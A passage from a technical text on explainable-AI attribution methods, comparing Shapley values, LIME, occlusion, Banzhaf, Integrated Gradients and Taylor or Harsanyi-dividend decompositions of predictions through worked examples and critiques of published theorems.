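Occlusion, Banzhaf and idealised LIME all fail additivity. Occlusion counts the joint 6 twice. Banzhaf happens to satisfy additivity on the running function, but it leaves half a unit unassigned in the study-room example. Idealised LIME gives scores for the running function that sum to 5 + 12h, which is more than 11 because h is above ½ at any finite kernel width. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, identify additivity as the property that separates SHAP from LIME, which is consistent with the table's results for idealised LIME.

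LIME as normally used loses more of these properties. For example, feature 3 is null in 6x₁²x₂ because the function does not contain it. If the sample consists of four masks (the empty one, feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and the full input), the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 6, and the only linear surrogate that matches all four gives the whole 6 to feature 3. If the sample instead has features 1 and 2 together in place of feature 2 alone, the surrogate gives the 6 to feature 2 and nothing to feature 1, although the two are interchangeable.

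Feature selection breaks linearity and consistency even when LIME uses every mask. With equal weights and K = 2, LIME keeps features 1 and 3 for the function 3x₁ + 2x₃, and feature 3 scores 2. For the full running function, LIME drops feature 3, so its score is 0. Feature 3's marginal contributions are 2 in both functions, so a consistent rule would give it the same score in both.

### Shapley's theorem

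In 1953, Shapley proved that only one rule has additivity, symmetry, the null-feature property and linearity for every possible v. The proof, as Sarpong and Commey set out, breaks v into simple unanimity games. The unanimity game u_T equals 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 of these games, one for each non-empty T, and any v with v(none) = 0 is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. We find the weights by starting with the smallest coalitions. The weight of T is v(T) minus the weights of all the smaller non-empty coalitions inside it.

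For the running function this gives 3u{1} + 2u{3} + 6u{1,2}. The properties settle each piece separately:

1. Features outside T are null, so they score 0.
2. Features inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they score the same.
3. By additivity the scores sum to the weight of the piece, so each member of T gets an equal part of it.

| Piece | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
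| 3u{1} | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2u{3} | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6u{1,2} | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Linearity lets us add the rows, which determines every attribution. So at most one rule can have the four properties. The Shapley value has all four because it averages marginal contributions that sum to the correct total in every order, so it is the only such rule.

All four properties are needed to rule out other methods. Without additivity, occlusion and Banzhaf also qualify. Without the null-feature property, we could give every feature the same score, 11/3 in the running function, and still satisfy the other three. Without linearity, we could give null features zero and divide the output equally among the rest. Without symmetry, we could give the 6 to whichever feature comes later in some fixed order. Symmetry is the property that determines how to split the 6, which the running function left open.

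### Young's theorem and the SHAP paper

In 1985 the game theorist H. Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic (as stated in van Batenburg 2025, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*). Efficiency is what we call additivity, and strong monotonicity is what we call consistency. Young's list of properties is shorter because consistency replaces both linearity and the null-feature property.

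Consistency can replace two other properties. The argument starts with a model whose output never changes. Its features are all interchangeable and their scores sum to 0, so each one scores 0. A null feature in any other model has the same marginal contributions as a feature of this constant model, so by consistency it also scores 0.

In the running function, feature 3 appears only in the piece 2u{3}. Its marginal contributions are the same as if that piece were the whole model, so it scores 2. Feature 2 appears only in 6u{1,2}, where symmetry gives it half of the 6, so it scores 3. Additivity leaves 11 − 2 − 3 = 6 for feature 1. The general proof works the same way, removing one piece at a time.

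Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1 adapts this result to explanations. They claim that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They omit symmetry, which they say is redundant in this setting, and offer a proof of the redundancy in the supplement.

We can test the claim with a rule that treats the features unequally. The rule always adds them in the order 1, 2, 3 and scores each feature by the change that adding it makes to the output. On the running function, the scores are 3, 6 and 2.

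- They sum to 11, as the contributions in any order do.
- If the input lacks a feature, we skip it and it scores 0.
- Each score is a single marginal contribution, so if all of a feature's marginal contributions stay the same or grow, its score cannot fall.

The rule has all three properties but is not the Shapley value, so the theorem is false as printed. The rule violates symmetry because, for the function 6x₁²x₂, it gives 0 to feature 1 and 6 to feature 2.

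Van Batenburg's thesis contains a counterexample of this kind, a method that removes features in a fixed order. An earlier online comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, proves more generally that any weighted average over orders has the properties in Theorem 1, provided the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Let p be the total weight on orders in which feature 1 comes before feature 2. The scores for the running function are then 9 − 6p, 6p and 2. With p = 1 we get (3, 6, 2), with p = 0 we get (9, 0, 2), and with p = ⅓ we get (7, 2, 2), the split that followed the powers of x₁ and x₂. Local accuracy, missingness and consistency therefore allow all four candidate lists from the first worked example and do not narrow down the split of the disputed 6.

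Both critics trace the error to the supplement, around Equation 9, where Lundberg and Lee swap features i and j and assume that the scores swap with them. That step is valid only if the rule ignores which feature is which, and this is a form of the symmetry they were trying to derive.

The formula printed in Theorem 1 also has an error in its weights, which is listed in the SHAP errata, according to the comment. Van Batenburg shows the effect with three features, one of them missing from the input. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the printed formula gives ½ to each of the two features present, so the attributions sum to only 1.

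Van Batenburg fixes this by applying consistency and symmetry only to features that the input contains, and proves that the Shapley value is then the only rule with local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry. Without that restriction, symmetry can clash with missingness. Suppose a model treats features 1 and 2 alike, and the input contains only feature 1. Missingness gives feature 2 a score of 0, and unrestricted symmetry then gives feature 1 a score of 0 too, which leaves nothing to account for the output.

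The correction doesn't change any SHAP scores, because the software computes Shapley values either way. But it weakens the argument that every other additive method must be inconsistent. The theorem still circulates in its original form, and Sarpong and Commey restate it without the symmetry condition in their 2026 survey.

### A tree method that fails consistency

Some methods fail consistency. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of Ando Saabas's method, which was the usual way to explain a single decision tree prediction before TreeSHAP. It follows the input down the tree, records the average prediction at each node, and credits each change in that average to the feature whose split produced it.

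They compare two trees. Tree A is the earlier fever-and-cough tree, which splits on fever first and outputs 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Tree B splits on cough first, and its output is the same as tree A's except that it is 10 higher whenever the patient has a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. For a patient with both symptoms, the average outputs along the path from root to leaf are 20, 40 and 80 in tree A, and 25, 50 and 90 in tree B.

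| Method | Tree A: fever | Tree A: cough | Tree B: fever | Tree B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in tree B than in tree A. Its marginal contribution rises from 20 to 25 without fever and from 40 to 45 with fever. Yet its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. The Saabas scores are additive in both trees, with sums of 60 and 65, so checking the totals would not reveal this inconsistency.

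*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) explains that such methods resemble using a single ordering of the features, taken from the tree's decision path. Saabas scores are inconsistent because that order changes when the tree does. The fixed-order rule above also uses a single order, but it is consistent because the order stays the same. With fever always first, cough would score 40 in tree A and 45 in tree B.

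Lundberg and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that without consistency we cannot reliably compare the scores of different features. To compare two features within one model, we also need symmetry, because consistency only compares one feature across two models. The fixed-order rule, for example, is consistent, yet it gives scores of 0 and 6 to two interchangeable features.

There is some evidence, from one model of one dataset, that the difference matters in practice. The same 2017 paper trained a model of 300 trees to predict a cognitive score for 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study, then grouped the participants by their attribution scores. Groups based on Shapley values explained more of the variation in the cognitive score than groups based on Saabas scores. The Saabas scores were still useful despite being inconsistent, since both sets of groups did better than groups based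 on the raw features, which did no better than chance.

### Do people divide credit this way?

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP agrees with human judgement. They recruited participants through an online marketplace and gave them two small problems.

In one study, with 30 people, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has either fever or cough alone, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. Participants divided the score of 2 for a patient with both symptoms between fever and cough. The Shapley values are 1 and 1. In a second study, with 52 people, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they win a dollar for each question the best man answered correctly. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because either of the two better men could have won the first four dollars alone, so they split them, and the best man gets the fifth. Lundberg and Lee report that people's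 explanations agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

Like the 34-person study, the sickness problem is a weak test because any additive and symmetric rule gives the two symptoms equal scores. The prize problem can distinguish between more rules, because someone might reasonably give the best man all $5 or divide the prize in proportion to the answers. But it is about sharing money, and its answers may not carry over to a model's prediction. The published comparison also uses the most common answer in each group, so we can't tell how widely people disagreed.

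### Whether the properties suit explanation

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) identify two reasons for using Shapley values to explain models: their mathematical properties and their fit with the purposes of explanation. They argue that mathematical problems arise when features are treated as the players in a game, and that fixing these problems adds complications, such as a need for causal reasoning.

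The properties don't all transfer equally well from dividing profits to explaining predictions. Additivity is a practical necessity when people divide a profit, because they must pay out exactly that profit, but explaining a prediction imposes no such requirement. Sundararajan and Najmi reasonably regard additivity as part of how one poses the attribution problem, but people who use occlusion are posing a different problem.

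One argument for linearity is that attribution forces a linear form on the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. Linearity is also convenient, since TreeSHAP relies on it to add up the scores of separate trees, but it helps only on a scale where the model is a sum.

The analogy with money is weakest for symmetry. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* points out that a team can subtract the cost of recruiting a member from its earnings, after which the order of recruitment is arbitrary. But we cannot subtract the cost of a medical test in dollars from a probability of infection. Doctors usually run cheap tests before expensive ones, so the order in which information arrives is meaningful, and weighting all orders equally ignores this.

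The comment illustrates this with a health worker who has a fever, no cough and a positive nasal swab. With invented but plausible numbers, the probability of COVID-19 rises from 0.10 with no information to 0.98 with all three facts. Fever adds 0.10 if the analyst learns of it first, but only 0.03 if the analyst learns of it after the swab result and before the cough check. The two rows below show the averages over all six orders and over only the two in which the swab comes last.

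| Orders counted | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, equally | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Swab last | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

Both rows sum to 0.88 and both rules are consistent. The second better describes what a clinic learns from a fever check if it always checks for fever before ordering a swab. In 2019, Frye and others proposed weighting the orders according to known causal relations. Many models, however, receive all their features at once. A user who rejects equal weights for such a model has to defend some other set, and the comment accepts equal weights as a reasonable default for tasks such as debugging.

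Sundararajan and Najmi raise a more general difficulty. All the properties are conditions on v, but users care about the model f, and depending on the removal rule, a property that holds for v may fail for f. They imagine a dataset in which almost every row is (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, with a very rare row (5, 5). One model takes only y as its input and outputs y². For the row (5, 5), its output of 25 is 22.5 above average, so y scores 22.5. A second model outputs x and doesn't use y, so we would expect y to still score 22.5 in the combined model x + y². But under the conditional rule, knowing either feature's value identifies the row, so x and y each get half of the total difference of 26.5, and y's score drops to 13.25.

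Linearity holds if we treat x and y as inputs to all three models. Each feature then scores 11.25 in the first model and 2 in the second, which correctly add up to 13.25. But x scores 11.25 in the first model even though that model ignores x. The properties are true of v, as the theorem requires, but they no longer mean what a user would take them to mean.

Consistency has the same weakness. In the earlier sample of ten patients, TreeSHAP with branch weights gave cough a score of 36 in the tree that splits on cough first. If we add 10 to the prediction whenever the patient has a cough and rebuild the tree to split on fever first, cough's score drops to 15.5, even though the model now depends on cough more. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rebuilt tree has different masked outputs and cough's marginal contributions to them are smaller. But a user who compares the two models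 will still see the inconsistency that TreeSHAP was meant to fix.

Lundberg and Lee stated their theorem for a given way of removing features, so this limits what the theorem proves but is not a further error. Sundararajan and Najmi address it by using a fixed baseline, a version they call Baseline Shapley. A feature that does not affect f is then null in v, a sum of models gives a sum of masked outputs, and rearranging a tree without changing its predictions leaves the attributions unchanged. The properties regain their ordinary meaning, but the user has to choose the baseline. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* instead redefines the scores, and reports that this removes some of their known limitations with almost no loss of speed.

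A longer list of properties would not settle which method to use, because sensible properties can conflict. Sundararajan and Najmi also list proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores should be proportional to the features' values. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (1, 3), the output is 64, and proportional scores are 16 and 48. Integrated Gradients gives these scores, but the Shapley values are 19 and 45. A user who finds proportionality more natural than consistency has a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients, and no theorem about Shapley values can prove that preference wrong.

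## Splitting a prediction into single-feature and interaction terms

For the running function f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₃ + 6x₁²x₂, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both assign the 3 units from the first term to feature 1 and the 2 units from the second term to feature 3. They differ only in how they divide the 6 units from the last term, which contains two features. We can see where they differ because the formula is a sum of simple terms. A neural network's formula does not have this form, but if the network is smooth enough, a Taylor expansion can rewrite it as such a sum. Deng and colleagues use the expansion to split a prediction into parts that involve one feature and parts that involve several.

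### The Taylor expansion

With one variable, the Taylor expansion rebuilds a function from its derivatives at a single point b:

f(x) = f(b) + f′(b)(x − b) + f″(b)(x − b)²/2! + f‴(b)(x − b)³/3! + …

The first two terms give the tangent line at b, and the third adds the curvature there. Differentiating (x − b)ᵏ k times produces k!, so dividing by k! gives the series the same derivatives as f at b.

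With several features, we can also differentiate first with respect to one feature and then with respect to another. Each term of the expansion has a list of powers κ = (κ₁, …, κₙ), one per feature, and equals

I(κ) = [∂^κ f(b) / (κ₁! … κₙ!)] × (x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ × … × (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ

Here ∂^κ f(b) is the derivative of f taken κ₁ times with respect to x₁, κ₂ times with respect to x₂ and so on, evaluated at the baseline b. It doesn't depend on the input, which enters only through the differences xᵢ − bᵢ.

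At the baseline (0, 0, 0), the running function has a slope of 3 with respect to x₁ (from 3 + 12x₁x₂), 0 with respect to x₂ (from 6x₁²) and 2 with respect to x₃. The only higher derivative that is non-zero there is the one taken twice with respect to x₁ and once with respect to x₂. It equals 12, and dividing by 2! × 1! gives the coefficient 6. The expansion therefore has three terms, 3x₁, 2x₃ and 6x₁²x₂, which add up to the original function.

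### Grouping the terms by feature

A neural network's expansion usually has infinitely many terms, but n features form only 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups. Deng and colleagues sort the terms by which features they contain, whatever the powers. The independent effect ψ(i) is the sum of all terms that contain feature i and no other. The interaction effect J(S) is the sum of all terms that contain every feature in S and no others, where S has at least two members. If the series adds up to the function, then

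f(x) = f(b) + Σ ψ(i) + Σ J(S)

For example, take 4x₁ + x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + x₁³x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The independent effect of feature 1 is 4 + 1 = 5, and the interaction effect of the pair is 5 + 1 = 6.

Deng and colleagues describe an interaction term as an AND pattern. In a face-recognition network, for example, a term might multiply the square of an eye feature by a nose feature and a mouth feature. The term contributes to the output only when all three features differ from their baseline values.

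For the running function, ψ(1) = 3, ψ(2) = 0, ψ(3) = 2 and J({1, 2}) = 6. All other interaction effects are zero. Feature 2 has no independent effect, but removing it lowers the output by 6 because it interacts with feature 1.

### From Taylor terms to masked outputs

Suppose we set feature i to its baseline value. The distance xᵢ − bᵢ becomes zero, which deletes every term containing feature i and leaves the others unchanged. With a fixed baseline, the masked output of a coalition T is therefore f(b) plus the effects of all the groups inside T. If we write J({i}) for ψ(i), this becomes

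v(T) = f(b) + Σ J(S), summed over all non-empty S inside T

In the running function, features 1 and 2 together give 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 = 9, as in the first table of masked outputs.

We can also work backwards from the masked outputs. To isolate the effect of the pair {1, 2}, we start with v({1, 2}) and subtract the outputs of the two features alone. Each of those outputs includes f(b), so we have subtracted it once too often and must add it back:

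J({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(none) = 9 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 6

For a group of any size, the rule is inclusion-exclusion, which alternates between adding and subtracting:

J(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all T inside S

The alternating sum leaves only the effect of S because everything else cancels. Each v(T) is a sum of effects. For any smaller group U inside S, there is a feature that is in S but not in U, and the coalitions that contain U form pairs that differ only in that feature. The two coalitions in each pair have opposite signs, so the effect of U cancels, and f(b) cancels in the same way. The effect of S occurs only in v(S), so it remains.

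Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend of S, a quantity from game theory. John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to describe what a coalition earns beyond what the smaller coalitions within it already earn. The proof of Shapley's theorem used these dividends as the weights (3, 2 and 6) of the simple games that make up the running function.

This equality gives interaction effects a definition that is practical to compute. Adding up the Taylor terms requires derivatives of every order, while computing the dividend of S requires only 2^|S| runs of the model, which is four for a pair of features and 1,024 for a group of ten. But the dividend gives only the group's total, so a method whose scores depend on the power of each feature in a term needs the separate Taylor terms.

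### Negative dividends

A dividend can be negative when features duplicate one another. In the earlier example "1 OR 1", each value alone has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which corrects the double count.

In *The Weighted Möbius Score*, Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) found this pattern in a language model's prompt. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo to join the last letters of the two words in a name. The prompt contained a worked example in three sentences, which gave the last letter of "Bill", the last letter of "Gates", and the two letters joined. They treated each sentence as a feature and scored the output 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The dividends below are averages over the 77 names, out of 100, that the model got wrong without the worked example.

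| Sentences | Dividend |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.571 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.987 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.571 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.558 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.558 |

The dividends sum to 1. The first sentence was enough to correct every answer, so the others had nothing to add, and the negative values for the pairs cancel their separate contributions. The value for all three sentences is positive because the three pairs together subtract too much, though it is easy to misread as a joint effect. The dividend of a large group is therefore hard to interpret without the dividends of the groups inside it.

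### When the series does not return the function

The equality between J(S) and the dividend requires that f have derivatives of every order at the baseline and that the series add up to f at the input and at every masked input. Deng and colleagues include an error term when they first write the expansion, but their proof uses the infinite series without one and so assumes convergence.

Even an infinitely differentiable function can break the second condition. Let g(x) = exp(−1/x²), with g(0) = 0. Near zero, g is flatter than any power of x, so all its derivatives at zero are zero. Now take f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁)g(x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Every Taylor term is zero, so J({1, 2}) = 0. But f(1, 1) = exp(−2) and the three other masked outputs are zero, so the dividend is exp(−2), or about 0.135.

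That function is unlikely to appear in a real model, but common components of neural networks have a related problem. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is smooth everywhere, yet *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) shows that its Taylor series around zero converges only for x between −π and π. The series fails beyond that range because 1 + eˣ is zero at the complex number x = iπ, so its logarithm is undefined there, and a Taylor series around zero cannot converge farther from zero than the nearest such point. *AMITE* (2020) gives a limit of π/2 for tanh, another common component.

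For a softplus unit with two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = log(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)), the Taylor series around a baseline of zeros diverges when the inputs sum to more than π. At the input (2, 2), the sum is 4. From the fourth power onwards, the non-zero terms are −1.33, 1.42, −1.73 and 2.24, and they keep growing in size, so adding more terms makes the approximation worse. The pair's dividend can still be computed from the four masked outputs, and is about 0.46.

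Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, overlook this limit. They consider functions that are analytic on a region, which means that near each point the function equals its Taylor series around that point. They assume that the series around the baseline converges across the whole region, which is false for softplus. They use this assumption to prove that a gradient-based method's scores for products of powers determine its scores for every analytic function. Their argument therefore works only when that series converges at the input.

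### ReLU networks and trees

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has a corner at zero. The derivative doesn't exist if the baseline lies on a corner, and otherwise the derivatives describe only the linear piece of the function around the baseline. Take f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The function is zero near the baseline, so its Taylor series there is zero. But the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the pair has a dividend of 1.

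Decision trees have the same problem because their outputs are constant except for sudden jumps. In the earlier fever-and-cough tree, every derivative that exists is zero, but the dividend of the two symptoms is 80 when the baseline is a symptom-free patient.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion doesn't apply to ReLU networks and suggest studying softplus networks instead, since softplus approximates ReLU. But the series becomes less useful as the approximation improves. The softplus function log(1 + e^(βz))/β approaches ReLU as β grows, but its series around zero converges only up to a distance of π/β, which is 0.31 for β = 10. Around a baseline further from zero, the series of a sharp softplus converges only slightly past ReLU's corner at zero. *Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) reports the same trade-off for the sigmoid,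 an S-shaped function whose series around zero converges over a range that shrinks to zero as the curve steepens towards a step.

Deng and colleagues tested the expansion on a three-layer sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits. They recomputed the scores of seven attribution methods using only the first- and second-order terms, and for every method the recomputed scores differed from the actual ones by less than 3% on average. But their baseline was the input plus random noise, which was probably close enough to the input for a few terms to suffice. The test is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of an expansion that starts from a black image.

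For ReLU networks and trees, it is therefore safer to define interaction effects as dividends and use the Taylor expansion to explain where they come from in smooth models.

### The split depends on the baseline

Whether an effect counts as an interaction depends on the baseline as well as the model. For the product x₁x₂, the expansion around any baseline is

x₁x₂ = b₁b₂ + b₂(x₁ − b₁) + b₁(x₂ − b₂) + (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

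At the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), only the last term is non-zero, so the whole output is an interaction effect. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the last term is zero and the whole output comes from the third term, which is the independent effect of feature 2.

With the baseline (−1, −1), the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to explain. The expansion still gives each feature an independent effect of −2 and the pair an interaction effect of 4.

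The 6 disputed units of the running function move in the same way:

| Baseline | f(b) | ψ(1) | ψ(2) | ψ(3) | J({1, 2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Every row sums to 11, and there is no interaction left to divide with the second and third baselines. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld give an example in which the dividends match the terms of a regression formula one by one, but this depends on their using zero as the baseline.

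If a model's output is a sum of one function per feature, the interaction effects are zero for every input and baseline. Otherwise, the interaction effect between two features can be zero with one baseline and nonzero with another, so a single effect of zero doesn't prove that the model treats the features separately.

### Synergy functions

Three related frameworks produce the same kind of split without a Taylor series. With a baseline of zeros, they all give 3, 2 and 6 for the running example function. They differ in what they split and in which explanation methods they can describe.

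Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend dividends from a single prediction to the whole model. They apply inclusion-exclusion at every input in a region, which produces a function for each group of features, called a synergy function. It depends only on the features in its group and is zero whenever any of them has its baseline value. For a + bx₁² + c sin x₂ + dx₁x₂², with a baseline of zeros, the synergy functions are bx₁² for feature 1, c sin x₂ for feature 2 and dx₁x₂² for the pair. A Taylor expansion would instead replace the sine with an infinite series of powers.

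The method needs a baseline but no derivatives. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient where its two inputs are equal, so Integrated Gradients is undefined on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The synergy functions of max(x₁, x₂) are still defined. For non-negative inputs, they are x₁ and x₂ for the single features and −min(x₁, x₂) for the pair.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every function has exactly one such decomposition. They also prove that no other way of scoring all the groups meets four conditions:

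- The scores account for the whole difference between f(x) and f(b).
- A group scores zero if it contains a feature that the model ignores.
- If a group scores zero for one function, adding that function to another doesn't change the group's score.
- A group scores zero if the output stays constant whenever all the features outside it are at their baseline values.

The last condition treats a feature at its baseline value as absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that methods of this kind may be unsuitable for those models.

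Unlike the fourteen-method account by Deng and colleagues, the framework covers methods that score groups of features as well as single features. For example, the Shapley-Taylor index extends the Shapley value to groups up to a chosen size, and Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice to score pairs. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives the pair ½ and each feature ¼, although neither feature has an effect alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct this by giving each synergy function of one or two features directly to its own group and using Integrated Hessians only for larger groups.

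Describing gradient-based methods this way, however, requires breaking synergy functions down into products of powers, which brings back the Taylor series and its limited range.

### Functional ANOVA

Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, is a statistical method dating back to the 1940s. The effect of a group of features is the model's average output when those features are fixed and the others vary, minus the overall average and the effects of all smaller groups within it. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define three versions, which handle absent features with a fixed baseline, a marginal average or a conditional average. They prove that the fixed-baseline version gives the same effects as the grouped Taylor terms, provided that the Taylor series represents the function.

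The marginal version is also close to the Taylor account. As with marginal Shapley values, each marginal effect is the average of the dividends computed with each row of the dataset as the baseline.

The conditional version can behave very differently. For the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, whose unused second feature copies the first, the effects are:

| Group | Marginal effect | Conditional effect |
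|---|---|---|
| {1} | ½ | ½ |
| {2} | 0 | ½ |
| {1, 2} | 0 | −½ |

The conditional version gives an interaction of −½ for a model that uses only one feature, because the second feature repeats information in the first. This number would mislead a user who wants to know how the model combines its inputs.

Fumagalli and colleagues observed the same behaviour in an experiment with four features, one of which was irrelevant to the outcome. When all the features had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional version gave the irrelevant one a single-feature effect about as large as those of the others. The fixed-baseline effects did not change with the correlation.

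Functional ANOVA requires a distribution for the absent features, but it covers SHAP with conditional averages and several global methods that Taylor terms do not. These global methods include partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies, and permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values increases the model's error.

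Sobol' indices, another group of global methods, divide the variance of the model's output among groups of features. Each share is the variance of a separate effect only if the features are independent. In a model of Californian house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found a negative value for latitude and longitude together, which cannot be a variance. They interpret it as redundancy between the two coordinates.

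The framework only partly covers LIME and some gradient-based methods. LIME weights masked inputs by distance, and these gradient-based methods use finer detail than the total for each group.

### The Weighted Möbius Score

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld split the masked outputs for a single input. Their starting point is the Möbius transform, the mathematical name for the inclusion-exclusion rule above, so their basic scores are the Harsanyi dividends. They then describe an attribution method as a table of weights. The entry w(S, T) is the fraction of T's dividend that the method gives to S:

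score(S) = Σ w(S, T) × dividend(T), summed over all groups T

This requires a way to remove features, but not derivatives or a particular removal rule. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call a method faithful if w(S, T) is zero whenever S and T share no features. This requirement is weak, because a method can meet it and still give a feature ten times the effect of a group containing that feature.

Since S can be a group of features, the score covers the Shapley-Taylor index and other interaction indices. It also covers ArchAttribute, which defines a group's score as the output when only that group is present minus the baseline output.

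The framework also extends to causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the "treatment" is the switch from the baseline to the input, and the features are the intermediate variables. The pure indirect effect of a feature is its dividend alone, which gives (3, 0, 2) for the running function. The total indirect effect adds the dividends of every group that contains the feature, which gives (9, 6, 2), the same scores as occlusion. The total indirect effect also fails in the same way as occlusion. In the experiment with last letters, it was zero for each of the three sentences, because no single sentence was necessary for the prediction.

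Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld used these measures to study BERT-large, a language model with 24 layers, on 100 sentences from film reviews. In one sentence, "not" and "bad" each lowered the positive rating, but their interaction raised it. On average, interactions between pairs of words were strongest in the lower layers and disappeared by the last layer, while single-position effects grew stronger. The interactions disappear at the end because of the model's design: the final classification uses only one position in the last layer, so no pair of positions can interact there. The gradual decline through the earlier layers is more informative about how the model combines words.

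The Weighted Möbius Score does not cover gradient-based methods. Its weights apply to a group's whole dividend, which is the same for 6x₁²x₂ and 6x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives the features different scores for these two terms, so describing that method requires the individual Taylor terms and their powers.

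## How each method distributes the terms

Once we have split a prediction into terms, an attribution method needs only a rule for how much of each term goes to each feature. Deng and colleagues derive such rules for fourteen methods, whose inventors had justified them in quite different ways. Some of the methods are nearly the same, and most of the others differ only in how they divide interactions among features.

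### The general formula

The score of feature i is a weighted sum of all the effects:

aᵢ = Σ w(i, j) ψ(j) + Σ w(i, S) J(S)

The first sum runs over the features j and the second over the groups S of two or more features. The number w(i, j) is the share of feature j's independent effect that goes to feature i, and w(i, S) is feature i's share of the interaction effect of S. Each method is defined by the values it gives these shares.

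Some methods treat the terms within a group differently depending on their powers. For these, Deng and colleagues give each Taylor term its own share:

aᵢ = Σ w(i, κ) I(κ)

We can usually recover w(i, S) by adding up what feature i receives from the terms of S and dividing by J(S). The division fails when the terms cancel. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂² at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the two terms are 1 and −1, so J({1, 2}) = 0. Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of ⅓ and −⅓, as explained below. Multiplying zero by a weight cannot produce these scores, so only the second formula can describe them.

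Either formula is informative only if the method's shares don't depend on the model. If the shares could change with every prediction, almost any list of scores would fit the formula, including a random one.

### Occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf

When feature i joins a coalition T, the output gains every term that contains i and otherwise only features already in T:

v(T with i) − v(T) = ψ(i) + Σ J(S), summed over groups S that contain i and whose other members are all in T

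Occlusion, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value each average these marginal contributions, with weights that sum to 1. Feature i therefore receives all of its independent effect and nothing from terms that do not contain it. When S contains i, the feature's share of J(S) is the total weight on coalitions that contain all the other members of S.

- Occlusion puts all its weight on the coalition of all other features, so each member's share is 1.
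- Under the Shapley value, each member is equally likely to be the last of S to arrive, so the share is 1/|S|.
- For the Banzhaf value, each of the other |S| − 1 members is present in half of the coalitions, so the share is 1/2^(|S| − 1).

For the running function f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₃ + 6x₁²x₂, these shares reproduce the scores found earlier.

Tang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to WeightedSHAP, a variant that adapts the coalition weights to the task. Each share is again a sum of coalition weights, but a feature receives exactly its independent effect only if the weights sum to 1.

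Deng and colleagues also cover two variants of occlusion. Occlusion-patch hides a block of pixels together and gives every pixel in the block the whole drop in output. Suppose features 1 and 3 form one block and feature 2 forms another. Hiding the first block lowers the output from 11 to 0, so features 1 and 3 both score 11. Feature 3's score includes the 3 units from feature 1 alone and the 6 units from the interaction between features 1 and 2, neither of which involves feature 3.

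Prediction Difference replaces a feature with several values in turn and averages the resulting drops in the model's output. If the replacement is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the scores are (4.5, 3, 1), because replacing a value of 1 with 1 changes nothing. Each replacement value sets a different baseline, with its own independent and interaction effects. For each baseline, the method gives a feature the full value of every effect that involves it, as occlusion does, and then averages over the baselines.

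### Does LIME have shares?

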